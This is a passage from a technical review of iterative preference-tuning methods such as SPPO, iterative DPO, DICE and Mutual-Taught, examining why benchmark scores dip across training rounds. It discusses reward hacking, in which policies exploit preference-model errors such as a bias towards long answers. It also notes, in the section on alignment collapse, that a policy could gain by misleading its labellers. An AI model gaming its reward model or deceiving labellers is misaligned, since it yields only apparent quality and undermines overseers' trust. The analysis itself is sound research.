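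Without the penalty, the model's answers became about four times as long. Liu and colleagues write that its length-controlled win rate was 12%, but their table gives 45.5%. The 12% appears to be the gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates, which was 12.1 percentage points.

The unpenalised model had the highest raw win rate on AlpacaEval and the lowest MT-Bench score. AlpacaEval's judge compares two answers and may favour the longer one because it includes more. MT-Bench's judge scores each answer separately, using a reference answer for some questions, so extra material may not raise the score, and it can introduce mistakes. Long first answers also leave more text for the model to handle in the second turn. Longer answers can therefore raise a model's AlpacaEval win rate while lowering its MT-Bench score.

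Length control reduces this disagreement but doesn't remove it. The unpenalised model's length-controlled win rate was still far above the starting model's, although its MT-Bench score had fallen. Some of that gain may be real improvement on single prompts. However, the model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. There were probably few comparisons between answers of similar length, so the correction probably depended heavily on its fitted formula.

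The fall of 0.18 on MT-Bench is small enough to be measurement error. The difference of 0.61 between the final models with and without the penalty is harder to explain that way, and their training differed mainly in the penalty. But Liu and colleagues trained each model only once and give no MT-Bench scores for the second round.

The length penalty blocked one exploit but left the preference model's other errors in place, and it didn't prevent every loss. In the penalised run, the GSM8K score rose from 72.02% to 73.69% in the first round, before the penalty applied, but fell to 66.41% and then 65.81%. In DPO tests by Rafailov and colleagues, a length penalty changed the trade-off between distance from the reference model and win rate, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

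Length is also a weak explanation for the first-round dip on Mistral. Iterative DPO's MT-Bench score fell by 0.49 in that round, while its AlpacaEval answers grew only 3% longer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the first-round models from SPPO and S-SPPO wrote AlpacaEval answers of almost the same average length, but their MT-Bench scores differed by 0.34. The length of MT-Bench answers may have changed more than that of AlpacaEval answers, but checking this would require the saved answers.

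### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

Chen and colleagues propose a different fault in PairRM. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they argue that PairRM often picks one answer with high confidence when both answers mean nearly the same thing. SPPO then trains the policy to treat a trivial difference as important.

SPPO is especially exposed to this because it uses the estimated win rate as a numerical target. For each kept answer, it minimises

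$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2$$

Here π_t is the policy at the start of the round, and P̂ is the answer's average chance of beating the five samples. An answer's comparison with itself counts as one half, so an answer that is certain to beat the other four has a win rate of 0.9. With Wu and colleagues' setting of η = 1,000, that answer's target log-ratio is 400, far beyond what a round of training could reach. In practice the target mostly determines how strongly training pushes the answer's probability up or down. This push is initially proportional to the distance of P̂ from one half, so an answer with a win rate of 0.9 gets four times the initial push of one with 0.6.

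To check how PairRM treats similar answers, Chen and colleagues converted each answer into a vector with a small encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Pairs with a similarity above 0.9 still had win rates far from one half. The pattern was the same with two other encoders.

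S-SPPO makes two corrections. The first moves the win rate towards one half in proportion to the similarity S of the winner and loser:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-S)\Big(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)$$

If S is 0.9, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and the training signal is a tenth as strong. The same response still wins, so an encoder error can weaken a useful signal but can't reverse it.

The second correction adds a loss term that pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart. Chen and colleagues were concerned that the model might stop distinguishing between different answers after training on many weakened targets.

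On MT-Bench, SPPO's score dipped in the first round on Mistral and declined gradually on Llama-3. S-SPPO avoided both drops, finishing at 7.66 on Mistral and 8.22 on Llama-3. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' explanation, but the paper's ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, doesn't test that explanation on MT-Bench. It covers only Llama-3 and reports only length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

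| Corrections used on Llama-3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (SPPO) | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| Win-rate correction only | 38.39 | 43.91 | 46.16 |
| Representation correction only | 37.01 | 43.79 | 45.20 |
| Both | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 |

Each correction seems to help a little, and the two together gave the best final model. But SPPO's win rate on this benchmark rose every round without them, so the results don't show which correction, if either, prevents a dip on MT-Bench.

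The ablation has another weakness. Its first row uses the scores Chen and colleagues report for Wu and colleagues' released models, not scores from a new run with both corrections switched off. Some of the difference between that row and the others could therefore come from the two teams' training set-ups. For instance, Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest PairRM win rate in each round, whereas Wu and colleagues carried forward the model from the first pass.

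The proposed mechanism also requires more than random errors. If PairRM picked winners at random among near-identical answers, its errors would push the policy in different directions on different prompts and partly cancel out. Such errors could make training less stable, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but a consistent loss of quality would be easier to explain if PairRM erred systematically, for example by favoring a certain style.

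Some of the confident verdicts may also be correct, because two solutions to a maths problem can have almost identical wording and differ by one minus sign. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose encoders often miss such details, but their correction did not lower scores on the maths benchmark GSM8K. The final S-SPPO models scored 44.2% on Mistral and 78.9% on Llama-3, against 44.0% and 78.2% for SPPO. SPPO's Llama-3 model also beat its starting model's 76.4% in this test, although Wu and colleagues had measured a slight fall.

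Reward hacking also doesn't easily explain the timing on Mistral. PairRM was equally overconfident in every round, so its errors should have kept doing harm, yet the MT-Bench score recovered. Chen and colleagues note that this kind of training often makes models repetitive. If answers became more alike over the rounds, the harm should have grown, which would fit the gradual decline on Llama better than the dip and recovery on Mistral.

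A more informative ablation would train Mistral with neither correction, with each one alone, and with both, using the same code and several seeds. Every round would be scored on MT-Bench. If the win-rate correction alone removed the first-round drop in score, that would be good evidence that overconfident rankings had caused the drop.

### Re-ranking as a test for over-optimisation

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO "has not resulted in over-optimization against the preference model". Their evidence is a re-ranking test in which each model writes 16 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt and PairRM picks the best. The win rates below are length-controlled.

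| Model | Win rate, one answer (%) | Win rate, best of 16 (%) | Length, one answer | Length, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11 | 22.45 | 1,676 | 1,529 |
| SPPO round 1 | 24.79 | 28.71 | 1,855 | 1,901 |
| SPPO round 2 | 26.89 | 31.23 | 2,019 | 2,035 |
| SPPO round 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 2,163 | 2,174 |
| Snorkel's final model | 26.39 | 29.97 | 2,736 | 2,616 |

Re-ranking is a sensible test because it moves the answers further towards what PairRM prefers without more training. If the policy had already passed the point where optimising for PairRM stops improving quality, re-ranking should lower quality. Instead, it raised the win rate by 3.6 percentage points for the final SPPO model, compared with 5.3 for the starting model. Selecting answers with PairRM therefore still helped after tuning, though less than at the start.

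But this evidence covers only AlpacaEval, where SPPO's score rose every round. Wu and colleagues report no re-ranking results on MT-Bench, where the score fell. PairRM may judge answers later in a conversation poorly even if it still judges answers to single prompts well.

A model can also pass this test after losing ability elsewhere. Snorkel's model gained 3.6 points from re-ranking, although its GSM8K score had fallen by about five points during tuning. In Liu and colleagues' penalised run, selecting from 64 answers with the training reward model raised the final length-controlled win rate from 50.5% to 61.6%, but the tuned model had also lost about six points on GSM8K. Re-ranking can only choose among answers the model still produces, so it won't reveal a fault that tuning has introduced into all 16 answers.

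The lengths in the table complicate the claim that PairRM favours long answers. The answers PairRM chose from the starting model's 16 were 9% shorter than that model's usual answers, while its choices from the SPPO models were 0.5% to 2.5% longer than those models' usual answers. Unless the two columns come from different sampling settings, PairRM's bias towards length was weak or absent before tuning. That is another reason to doubt that this bias caused the first-round dip, though it could still have affected later rounds, once the policy was producing answers that PairRM judged less reliably.

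Researchers could easily run the same test on MT-Bench by drawing 16 answers at each turn, letting PairRM choose one, and comparing the scores with those for a single answer. If re-ranking helped the starting model but hurt the first-round model, over-optimisation would become a much stronger explanation for the dip. If it helped both, the cause would more likely be something other than PairRM's ranking of individual answers.

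### Choosing settings with the same preference model

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM's win rates to choose the training settings for the SPPO models. Testing on held-out prompts guards against settings that suit only the training prompts, but not against PairRM's faults, because PairRM has the same faults on new prompts.

Selecting settings this way resembles best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Some candidates score well because they write better answers and others because they exploit PairRM, and the two can't be told apart by their PairRM win rates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, even after the gold score had begun to fall. Choosing settings by proxy score therefore tends to favour those that move the policy further, even past the point where the gold score peaks.

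PairRM ranked IPO's third-round model above SPPO's. IPO's model had a length-controlled win rate of 20.06% on AlpacaEval, against 28.53% for SPPO's, and scored 37.45% on GSM8K, against 42.68%. A team that used PairRM to choose between the two methods would therefore have picked the model that was worse on both tests.

The average reward during training has the same limitation, since it would rise whether the answers were improving or the policy was learning to exploit the reward model. Liu and colleagues reported that their reward model's average score for the training answers rose from −6.57 to −5.28 and then −4.31 over three rounds, and took this as a sign that the answers were improving.

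Wu and colleagues don't report scores for the settings they rejected, so their results can't show how much this selection contributed to the dip. A team with saved checkpoints could find out by choosing settings again with a preference model that wasn't used in training. The held-out prompts would need to include conversations with follow-up questions, because otherwise a setting that weakens second-turn answers could still look best.

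## Distribution shift in answers, prompts and conversations

A preference model is trained on one collection of answers, and the policy is trained on one collection of prompts. Distribution shift occurs when either is later used on data unlike its training data. The policy may start to write kinds of answers that the preference model was not trained on. The training prompts may leave out skills that a benchmark tests, or the policy may learn less from them each time a developer reuses them. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench also continue the conversation after the first answer, while training usually stops there.

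### Answers the preference model has not seen

As tuning changes the policy, a fixed reward model has to score answers that are less and less like those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues saw this as the main cause of over-optimisation. The harm should therefore appear mostly in later rounds. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons between the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them.

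Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this remedy over four rounds. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a policy trains against a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

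In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model marked the better one. A new proxy learned from these labels, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds and measured quality on 2,000 unseen instructions. They varied what each round kept from earlier ones.

| Choice | Options tested | Result |
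|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward the policy optimises | Latest proxy, the mean or minimum score across all proxies, or one proxy with averaged weights | No clear gain over the latest proxy at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and minimum came close to keeping all the data |
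| Policy at the start of a round | Supervised model, previous round's policy, or a blend | Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at such high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found a mismatch that average scores did not fully show, which grew again at high divergence in every round.

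Retraining the reward model did not rescue a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in round two, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. With the same way of choosing data but a fresh start from the supervised model, the policy improved every round. The researchers attribute the difference to a loss of variety in the answers, which leaves later rounds little to choose between. (They also write that the last round was the best for every method, which this result contradicts.)

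SPPO keeps its preference model fixed and starts each round from the previous policy. If over-optimisation had caused its first-round fall on MT-Bench, the score should not have recovered, judging by this simulation. The comparison is loose, because 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a very small model can do far more damage than SPPO's roughly 310 updates per round. But the timing of the fall is separate evidence against an outdated preference model as the cause. In SPPO's first round, PairRM ranked answers from the untuned starting model, so the mismatch that tuning creates had not yet affected the rankings.

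### Reward models that learn from the policy

Collecting new human comparisons every round is expensive. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that a round of tuning usually improves the answers. After a policy update, the old and new policies each answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to score the new policy's answer higher.

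The assumption will sometimes be wrong, so a filter checks each pair with the reward model from before the update. Let

$$\Delta r(x) = r_{\mathrm{old}}(x, y_{\mathrm{new}}) - r_{\mathrm{old}}(x, y_{\mathrm{old}})$$

be the amount by which the old reward model prefers the new answer. The method discards the pair if Δr(x) is below zero by at least one standard deviation of the scores for the old policy's answers. Pairs with a smaller negative difference stay in, to keep the reward model from fitting the new policy's style too closely. The training data also include pairs that the original reward model ranked, so that it doesn't forget its earlier preferences.

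Shi and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and split UltraFeedback into three portions. For Mutual-Taught, they used one portion for the first policy update, one for the reward model and one for the second policy update. The methods they compared it with used all three portions to train the policy.

| Method and benchmark (%) | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught, AlpacaEval length-controlled | 23.1 | 38.4 | 54.1 | – |
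| Iterative DPO, AlpacaEval length-controlled | 23.1 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| SPPO, AlpacaEval length-controlled | 23.1 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 46.4 |
| Mutual-Taught, Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 33.9 | 38.4 | – |
| Iterative DPO, Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 30.3 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| SPPO, Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 30.6 | 34.4 | 33.6 |

Mutual-Taught finished ahead of iterative DPO with fewer policy updates, but retraining the reward model can't explain its whole lead. After the first update, before any retraining, it already led by 4.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. After the second update, it led by 10.7 and 5.1 points, so retraining had added at most about 6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 on Arena-Hard by then.

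Shi and colleagues also tested the reward models on another policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was the starting model of the main SPPO run. They gave it a single round of DPO with each version of the reward model. Its length-controlled win rate was 42.0% with the original version, 45.5% with the version updated once and 46.8% with the version updated twice. Because only the reward model changed, this is better evidence that retraining improved the rankings.

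The reward model's average score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, rose from 84.7 to 85.8 and then 87.0. The first rise came from reasoning, which gained 9.4 points, while the chat, hard chat and safety scores all fell. Hard chat and safety recovered after the next update. A retrained preference model can therefore become less accurate in some areas for one round even as its average improves, and the policy may then learn from those worse rankings.

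Mutual-Taught could also reinforce a drop in quality that its reward model doesn't detect. If a round made answers to follow-up questions worse and the old reward model didn't detect the change, the new answers would pass the filter and the reward model would learn to score them higher. The experiments don't test this, because neither AlpacaEval nor Arena-Hard has follow-up questions.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this kind of feedback mathematically. When a reward model retrains on the policy's answers, every change to the policy also changes the future reward model. They ask what the policy would optimise if it took that effect into account. In their basic setting, where the reward model learns from a score for each answer, the policy would maximise an effective reward

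$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

Here I(x,y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if answer y counted slightly more in its training. The vector ḡ is the direction that raises the average reward for the policy's answers. Their inner product is positive when giving y more weight would raise that average, and negative when it would lower it.

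A simplified version shows why the extra term can protect quality. If U(x,y) is the answer's true quality and the reward model minimises squared error, the term becomes roughly

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where ∇r describes how the answer's reward responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. The term is negative for an overrated answer and positive for an underrated one, so it steers the policy away from the reward model's mistakes. Standard training leaves it out. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then exploits those mistakes and produces data that reinforces them, which they call alignment collapse.

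Once the policy produces an overrated answer, accurate labels can correct the rating only if the reward model can represent the correction. In small simulations with a known measure of quality, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to fit that measure, and a larger reward model made standard training much better. Wolf and colleagues' larger reward models also did better. The labels must also stay accurate, but the exact term favours any answer that raises future rewards, so a policy that could mislead its labellers would gain by doing so.

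The test on language models was small, with a policy of one billion parameters and a reward model in which only the final layer was trained. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A separate language model then compared the final policies' answers on 817 TruthfulQA questions. The simplified correction won 440 comparisons against standard training and lost 256, but it used extra information from the model that supplied the preference labels, which may explain part of its advantage. A version without this information, which estimates the error from successive reward models, won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. The reported one-sided p-value for this version is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

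These comparisons suggest that the correction helps, but they don't show that standard training gets worse from round to round. The proposed feedback also can't explain the SPPO dip, because PairRM was never retrained. It is more relevant to methods such as Self-Rewarding and Mutual-Taught, where, if it occurs, losses should grow over the rounds.

### Prompts that leave out a skill

A model's ability at a task can decline when later training doesn't exercise it, which researchers call forgetting. Meta describes an example in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an earlier family of chat models. For the first few rounds, Meta trained each version only on answers sampled from the version before. The model improved overall, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data and reported that this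 dealt with the problem. It gave no figures for the loss or the recovery.

Forgetting of this kind should weaken particular skills until the training data covers them again. That fits the decline in maths, coding and reasoning in He and colleagues' runs, since UltraFeedback isn't designed for maths and coding. It fits the SPPO dip less well, because SPPO's GSM8K score rose in the first round.

Replay means returning old examples to the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the S-SPPO team) measured its effect in DICE, a method described in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. DICE starts with a model already trained with one stage of DPO and uses the model's own probabilities to rank its new answers. It then mixes the new pairs with pairs from the original DPO data.

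On a model based on Zephyr-7B, the best length-controlled win rate over two rounds was 18.88% with new pairs only, 20.71% with an equal mix of new and old pairs, and 13.40% with old pairs only. On a Llama-3-8B model, the best mix contained 10% old pairs and reached 27.55%, against 26.93% without replay of old pairs. That 0.6-point gain is too small to separate from chance, and the two settings had equal Arena-Hard scores. Replay may matter more for some models than for others. The experiments did not include scores for individual skills, so the results don't show whether replay prevented forgetting in Meta's sense.

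Repeated training on old answers alone can evidently hurt one model badly and barely affect another. A second round of DPO on the same fixed pairs cut Zephyr's win rate from 13.40% to 4.96%, well below its starting score of 12.69%. The same treatment slightly raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval score, from 20.22% to 21.04%.

### Prompts that stop teaching

A prompt teaches a model most when some of its answers are good and others bad. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, the model is right with probability p, and it writes n independent answers. The chance of getting at least one of each is

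$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that five answers, the number used in SPPO, include both a correct and an incorrect one is about 94% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.9 and 5% when p is 0.99. As the model masters its training prompts, fewer of them yield a useful pair. Chat training can always pair the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked one, but when the answers are almost equally good, the ranking depends more on the preference model's errors.

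DICE used the same prompts in every round. Chen and colleagues extended it to three rounds, and did the same for a comparison method in which a language model grades the answers. These are the length-controlled win rates.

| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Zephyr | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| DICE, Llama-3 | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
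| Prompted grading, Zephyr | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Prompted grading, Llama-3 | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

DICE's score fell by almost 7 points in the third round on both models, far more than the usual sampling error on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues suggest that using different prompts in each round might have reduced the fall, but they didn't test this. The Llama-3 results for prompted grading offer some support, since that method ranked answers differently and its score also fell, by about 5 points. On Zephyr, though, its score barely changed in the third round.

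The way DICE ranks answers could also explain its fall. Before a penalty for length, its reward for an answer is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y|x)}$$

where π_{t−1} is the latest policy and π_{t−2} the one before it. The reward is high for answers that the last round made more likely. If that round strengthened a bad habit, the next round's rankings would favour the same habit, and new prompts wouldn't correct it. To separate the two explanations, a team could repeat the third round with new prompts and leave the ranking method alone.

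A study of maths and programming shows the supply of useful examples more directly. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a model write several programs for each problem and ran them all on the same test inputs. They presumed that the most common output for each input was correct, and used programs that matched enough of these outputs as the winners in preference pairs.

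The researchers checked the presumed outputs against known correct programs for one set of training problems. The share of correct outputs rose from 62.68% to 66.80% after one round, then stayed about the same at 66.75%. They argue that once the presumed outputs stop getting more accurate, the model can't collect more correct solutions from a fixed set of prompts, so it stops learning.

That describes a plateau more than a fall. The programming model's score on the matching test set was still rising, from 18.0% to 19.1%, when the labels levelled off, possibly because the model was getting new problems each round.

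The maths results show a similar contrast. Mathstral-7B, which reused its prompts, scored 67.8%, 68.6% and 68.2% on the MATH benchmark over three rounds. Llama-3.1-8B, which had new prompts each round, improved in all five of its rounds, from 55.9% to 57.8%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two models began at different levels and used prompts from different collections, and because Mathstral's 0.4-point fall in the third round amounts to about 20 of the benchmark's 5,000 problems.

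Jiao and colleagues also suggest that adding a new kind of prompt can cause a mismatch. Scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, did not improve overall after the researchers added problems from a collection called xCodeEval. They point out that these problems all require programs that read standard input and print an output, unlike the benchmark tasks. After the addition, the HumanEval score fell from 79.3% to 73.8% in one series but rose from 76.8% to 81.7% in the other. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these changes amount to nine and eight problems, and chance is at least as good an explanation as the new prompts.

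When a run reuses prompts that the model has little left to learn from, its scores should level off or fall in later rounds. Nemotron-4's small drop on MT-Bench in the third round is consistent with this, since NVIDIA used one set of preference examples throughout. Scores can also fall with new prompts. Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO run used new prompts each round and still lost nearly 2 points on AlpacaEval in the third.

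In SPPO's first round, every prompt was new to the process, so exhaustion can't explain that fall. The first portion of prompts could have differed from the others, but a random split would make a large difference very unlikely. If 5% of all prompts were of some type, that type would almost always make up between 4.7% and 5.3% of a random portion of 20,000. Training on the same portions in a different order would show whether the first portion caused the fall, because a fall caused by that portion would move to whichever round used it.

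### Single prompts and second turns

Every MT-Bench question has a follow-up, but UltraFeedback stores each prompt as a single instruction. As a result, few if any of the roughly 60,000 prompts in the SPPO runs gave the model practice in continuing a conversation. Meta-Rewarding's prompts were also single-turn, but some of Nemotron-4's had two turns.

The losses for DPO and SPPO contain only the probabilities of answers to training prompts. When those prompts are single questions, training never measures the probability of a second answer given the first question, the first answer and the second question. Each update still changes that probability, because the same weights produce both answers. The penalty for departing from the reference policy does little to limit this change, because it too compares the policies only on the training prompts. A model could stay close to its reference policy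 on single instructions and move much further away in conversations.

The model's own first answer is a second source of change, and the test with shared first answers described earlier can separate the two. Let S(a, b) be the average second-turn mark when model a writes the first answer and model b writes the reply. If 0 is the starting model and 1 the tuned one, the change in the second-turn score is

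$$S(1,1)-S(0,0) = \big[S(1,0)-S(0,0)\big] + \big[S(1,1)-S(1,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the tuned model's first answers when the starting model writes the replies. The second is the effect of having the tuned model write the replies in those same conversations instead. In SPPO's first round, S(0,0) was 7.25 and S(1,1) was 6.79. If S(1,0), the starting model's score when it continues from the tuned model's first answers, were 6.85, those answers would account for 0.40 of the 0.46 lost. If it were 7.20, they would account for only 0.05. Measuring S(1,0) would take 80 new replies and marks. Measuring S(0,1) too would show whether the tuned model also struggles after the starting model's answers.

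SPPO's published first-turn average fell by only 0.15 in that round. If each mark lost on a first answer also took one mark off the second, carried-over mistakes would explain about a third of the second-turn fall. They could explain more if one error ruins a whole follow-up, as can happen in maths. Longer first answers are an unlikely cause if MT-Bench answers grew as AlpacaEval answers did. The AlpacaEval answers were 11% longer than the starting model's after round one and 29% longer after round three, but the second-turn score had recovered by then.

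Graf and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3 is the best evidence that conversational training data helps. Adding multi-turn conversations to the DPO data greatly narrowed the gap between the model's answers in conversation and its answers to single prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the earlier answers in every test conversation, so the improvement must have come from how the model replied, not from better first answers.

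A lack of conversational practice explains where SPPO lost points better than when it lost them. All three rounds used the same kind of prompt, so by this explanation the loss should have lasted or grown, as it did in Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO run. But SPPO's second-turn score rose by 0.55 after round one without any added practice in conversation.

General improvement may have made up for the loss. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, DPO on single prompts alone also made the model much better in conversation, which suggests that much of what a model learns from single prompts carries over to conversations. A quick early loss in handling follow-ups, combined with a slower general gain, would make the score fall and then recover. Something other than UltraFeedback prompts and PairRM must determine whether the early loss occurs, because He and colleagues' iterative DPO run used both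 and its second-turn score rose slightly in the first round.

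## How repeated updates change the model

SPPO and most iterative DPO runs use the newest model as the next reference policy, so the penalty keeps the model close to a reference that changes every round. The loss and the errors in the rankings both affect how far the model can drift and whether later rounds undo or repeat earlier mistakes.

### How drift adds up over rounds

In the exact solution given earlier, a round turns its reference policy π_t into

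$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where r_t is the reward in that round and ∝ means "proportional to". Replacing π_t by the same formula for the round before, and so on back to the starting policy π_0, gives the policy after T rounds:

$$\pi_T(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

He and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the reward r is the same in every round, the sum over T rounds is T times r, so T rounds with penalty β have the same effect as one round with penalty β/T. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one round at about 0.033. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 in one round at β = 0.1 and about 20 in three.

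The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but not its total drift. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance v. Each round then moves the policy by a KL divergence of v/(2β²) from its reference policy. After T rounds, the divergence from the starting model is T² times that amount. Over three rounds, the penalized divergences add up to three times that of a single round, but the divergence from the starting model is nine times as large.

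Real training stops well short of the exact solution, but the changes from each round still add up, because log(π_T/π_0) is the sum of log(π_{t+1}/π_t) over all rounds, whatever loss is used. In SPPO, η = 1,000 corresponds to β = 0.001, a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. The small number of updates per round and the low learning rate probably do more than this penalty to limit how far the model moves in each round.

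SPPO's reward also changes from round to round, because it is an answer's win rate against the current policy. Wu and colleagues prove that this process approaches an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. But their proof applies to a mixture of the policies from all rounds, and it assumes a smaller η when more rounds are planned. It doesn't establish that every round improves on the last, or that the final policy is the best. The preference model also decides which policy wins in this proof, so a fall on MT-Bench doesn't contradict it.

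### Errors that average out and errors that recur

The same formula shows what happens to mistakes in the rankings. Write the reward in round t as r + e_t, where r is the true reward and e_t is the error. The exponent after T rounds then contains

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(r+e_t) = T\,r + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_t$$

Over T rounds, the signal grows in proportion to T. If the errors in different rounds are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, their sum has a standard deviation of only √T × s. If the same error e recurs every round, the sum is T × e and grows as fast as the signal.

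For example, suppose one answer is truly better than another by 1 unit of reward, and the error in that difference has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. After one round, training has a 25% chance of having favoured the worse answer. If the errors are independent between rounds, that chance falls to 12% after three rounds and 2% after ten, but if the same error recurs each round, it stays at 25%.

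An early dip can therefore recover if the effect of bad luck in the first round is larger than the signal from one round but smaller than the signal from three. This inference from the formula assumes that each round reaches its exact solution, that the true reward stays the same, and that the benchmark score follows the accumulated reward.

SPPO's MT-Bench scores on Mistral are consistent with this account but barely test it, because they are equally consistent with no underlying improvement. The score changed by −0.30, +0.28 and +0.10 over the three rounds, an average gain of 0.03 per round with a standard deviation of about 0.30.

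The source of an independent error that large is harder to explain. To lower a whole benchmark score, an error has to push in the same direction on many prompts in one round and then change in the next. PairRM and the source of the prompts stayed the same, so faults in either should recur. But random variation in sampling and training differs between rounds, and PairRM may make different mistakes on the starting model's answers than on those of later models.

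He et al. derive a related trade-off for iterative DPO. They give an upper limit on how far the final policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. One part of this limit shrinks as 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. The other part comes from having limited data and grows with √T in their summary. The full formula also contains a sum over rounds, and if the terms of that sum don't shrink, the second part grows roughly in proportion to T. A higher limit allows a larger shortfall but doesn't show that scores will fall.

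APO adds to the accumulation on purpose. Let π̂_t and π̂_{t+1} be the policies at the end of two successive rounds of training. Before the next round, APO moves further in the direction of the latest change:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \hat\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\left(\frac{\hat\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\hat\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

He et al. use α = 0.3 and approximate the step by adding 30% of the difference between the two models' weights. The final model comes from ordinary training, without a last extrapolation. Over three rounds, their formula counts the first round's reward 1.39 times, the second's 1.30 times and the third's once. The total is 3.69 instead of 3, and errors in the first round count the most. This fits APO's larger loss in maths, coding and reasoning, if the cause of that loss was already present in the first round.

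### When both answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. Log-ratios of −1 and −5 give the same loss as +4 and 0, because the gap is 4 in both cases. In the first case, the winner has dropped to 37% of its original probability and the loser to 0.7%. Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must have gained probability, and the preference model may never have ranked them.

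A small training step on one pair shows when this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which are the directions in the model's weights that raise each log-probability fastest. DPO moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so to a first approximation

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w|x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l|x) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

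The gap changes in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the winner becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's gradient to be longer. Two answers to one prompt often share many words and phrases, so a step that makes the loser less likely can also make the winner less likely.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They calculate that the loss is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as sensitive to the loser's probability as to the winner's. This ratio grows without limit as the loser's probability approaches zero. They argue that DPO then mostly lowers the losers' probabilities and no longer controls the winners'.

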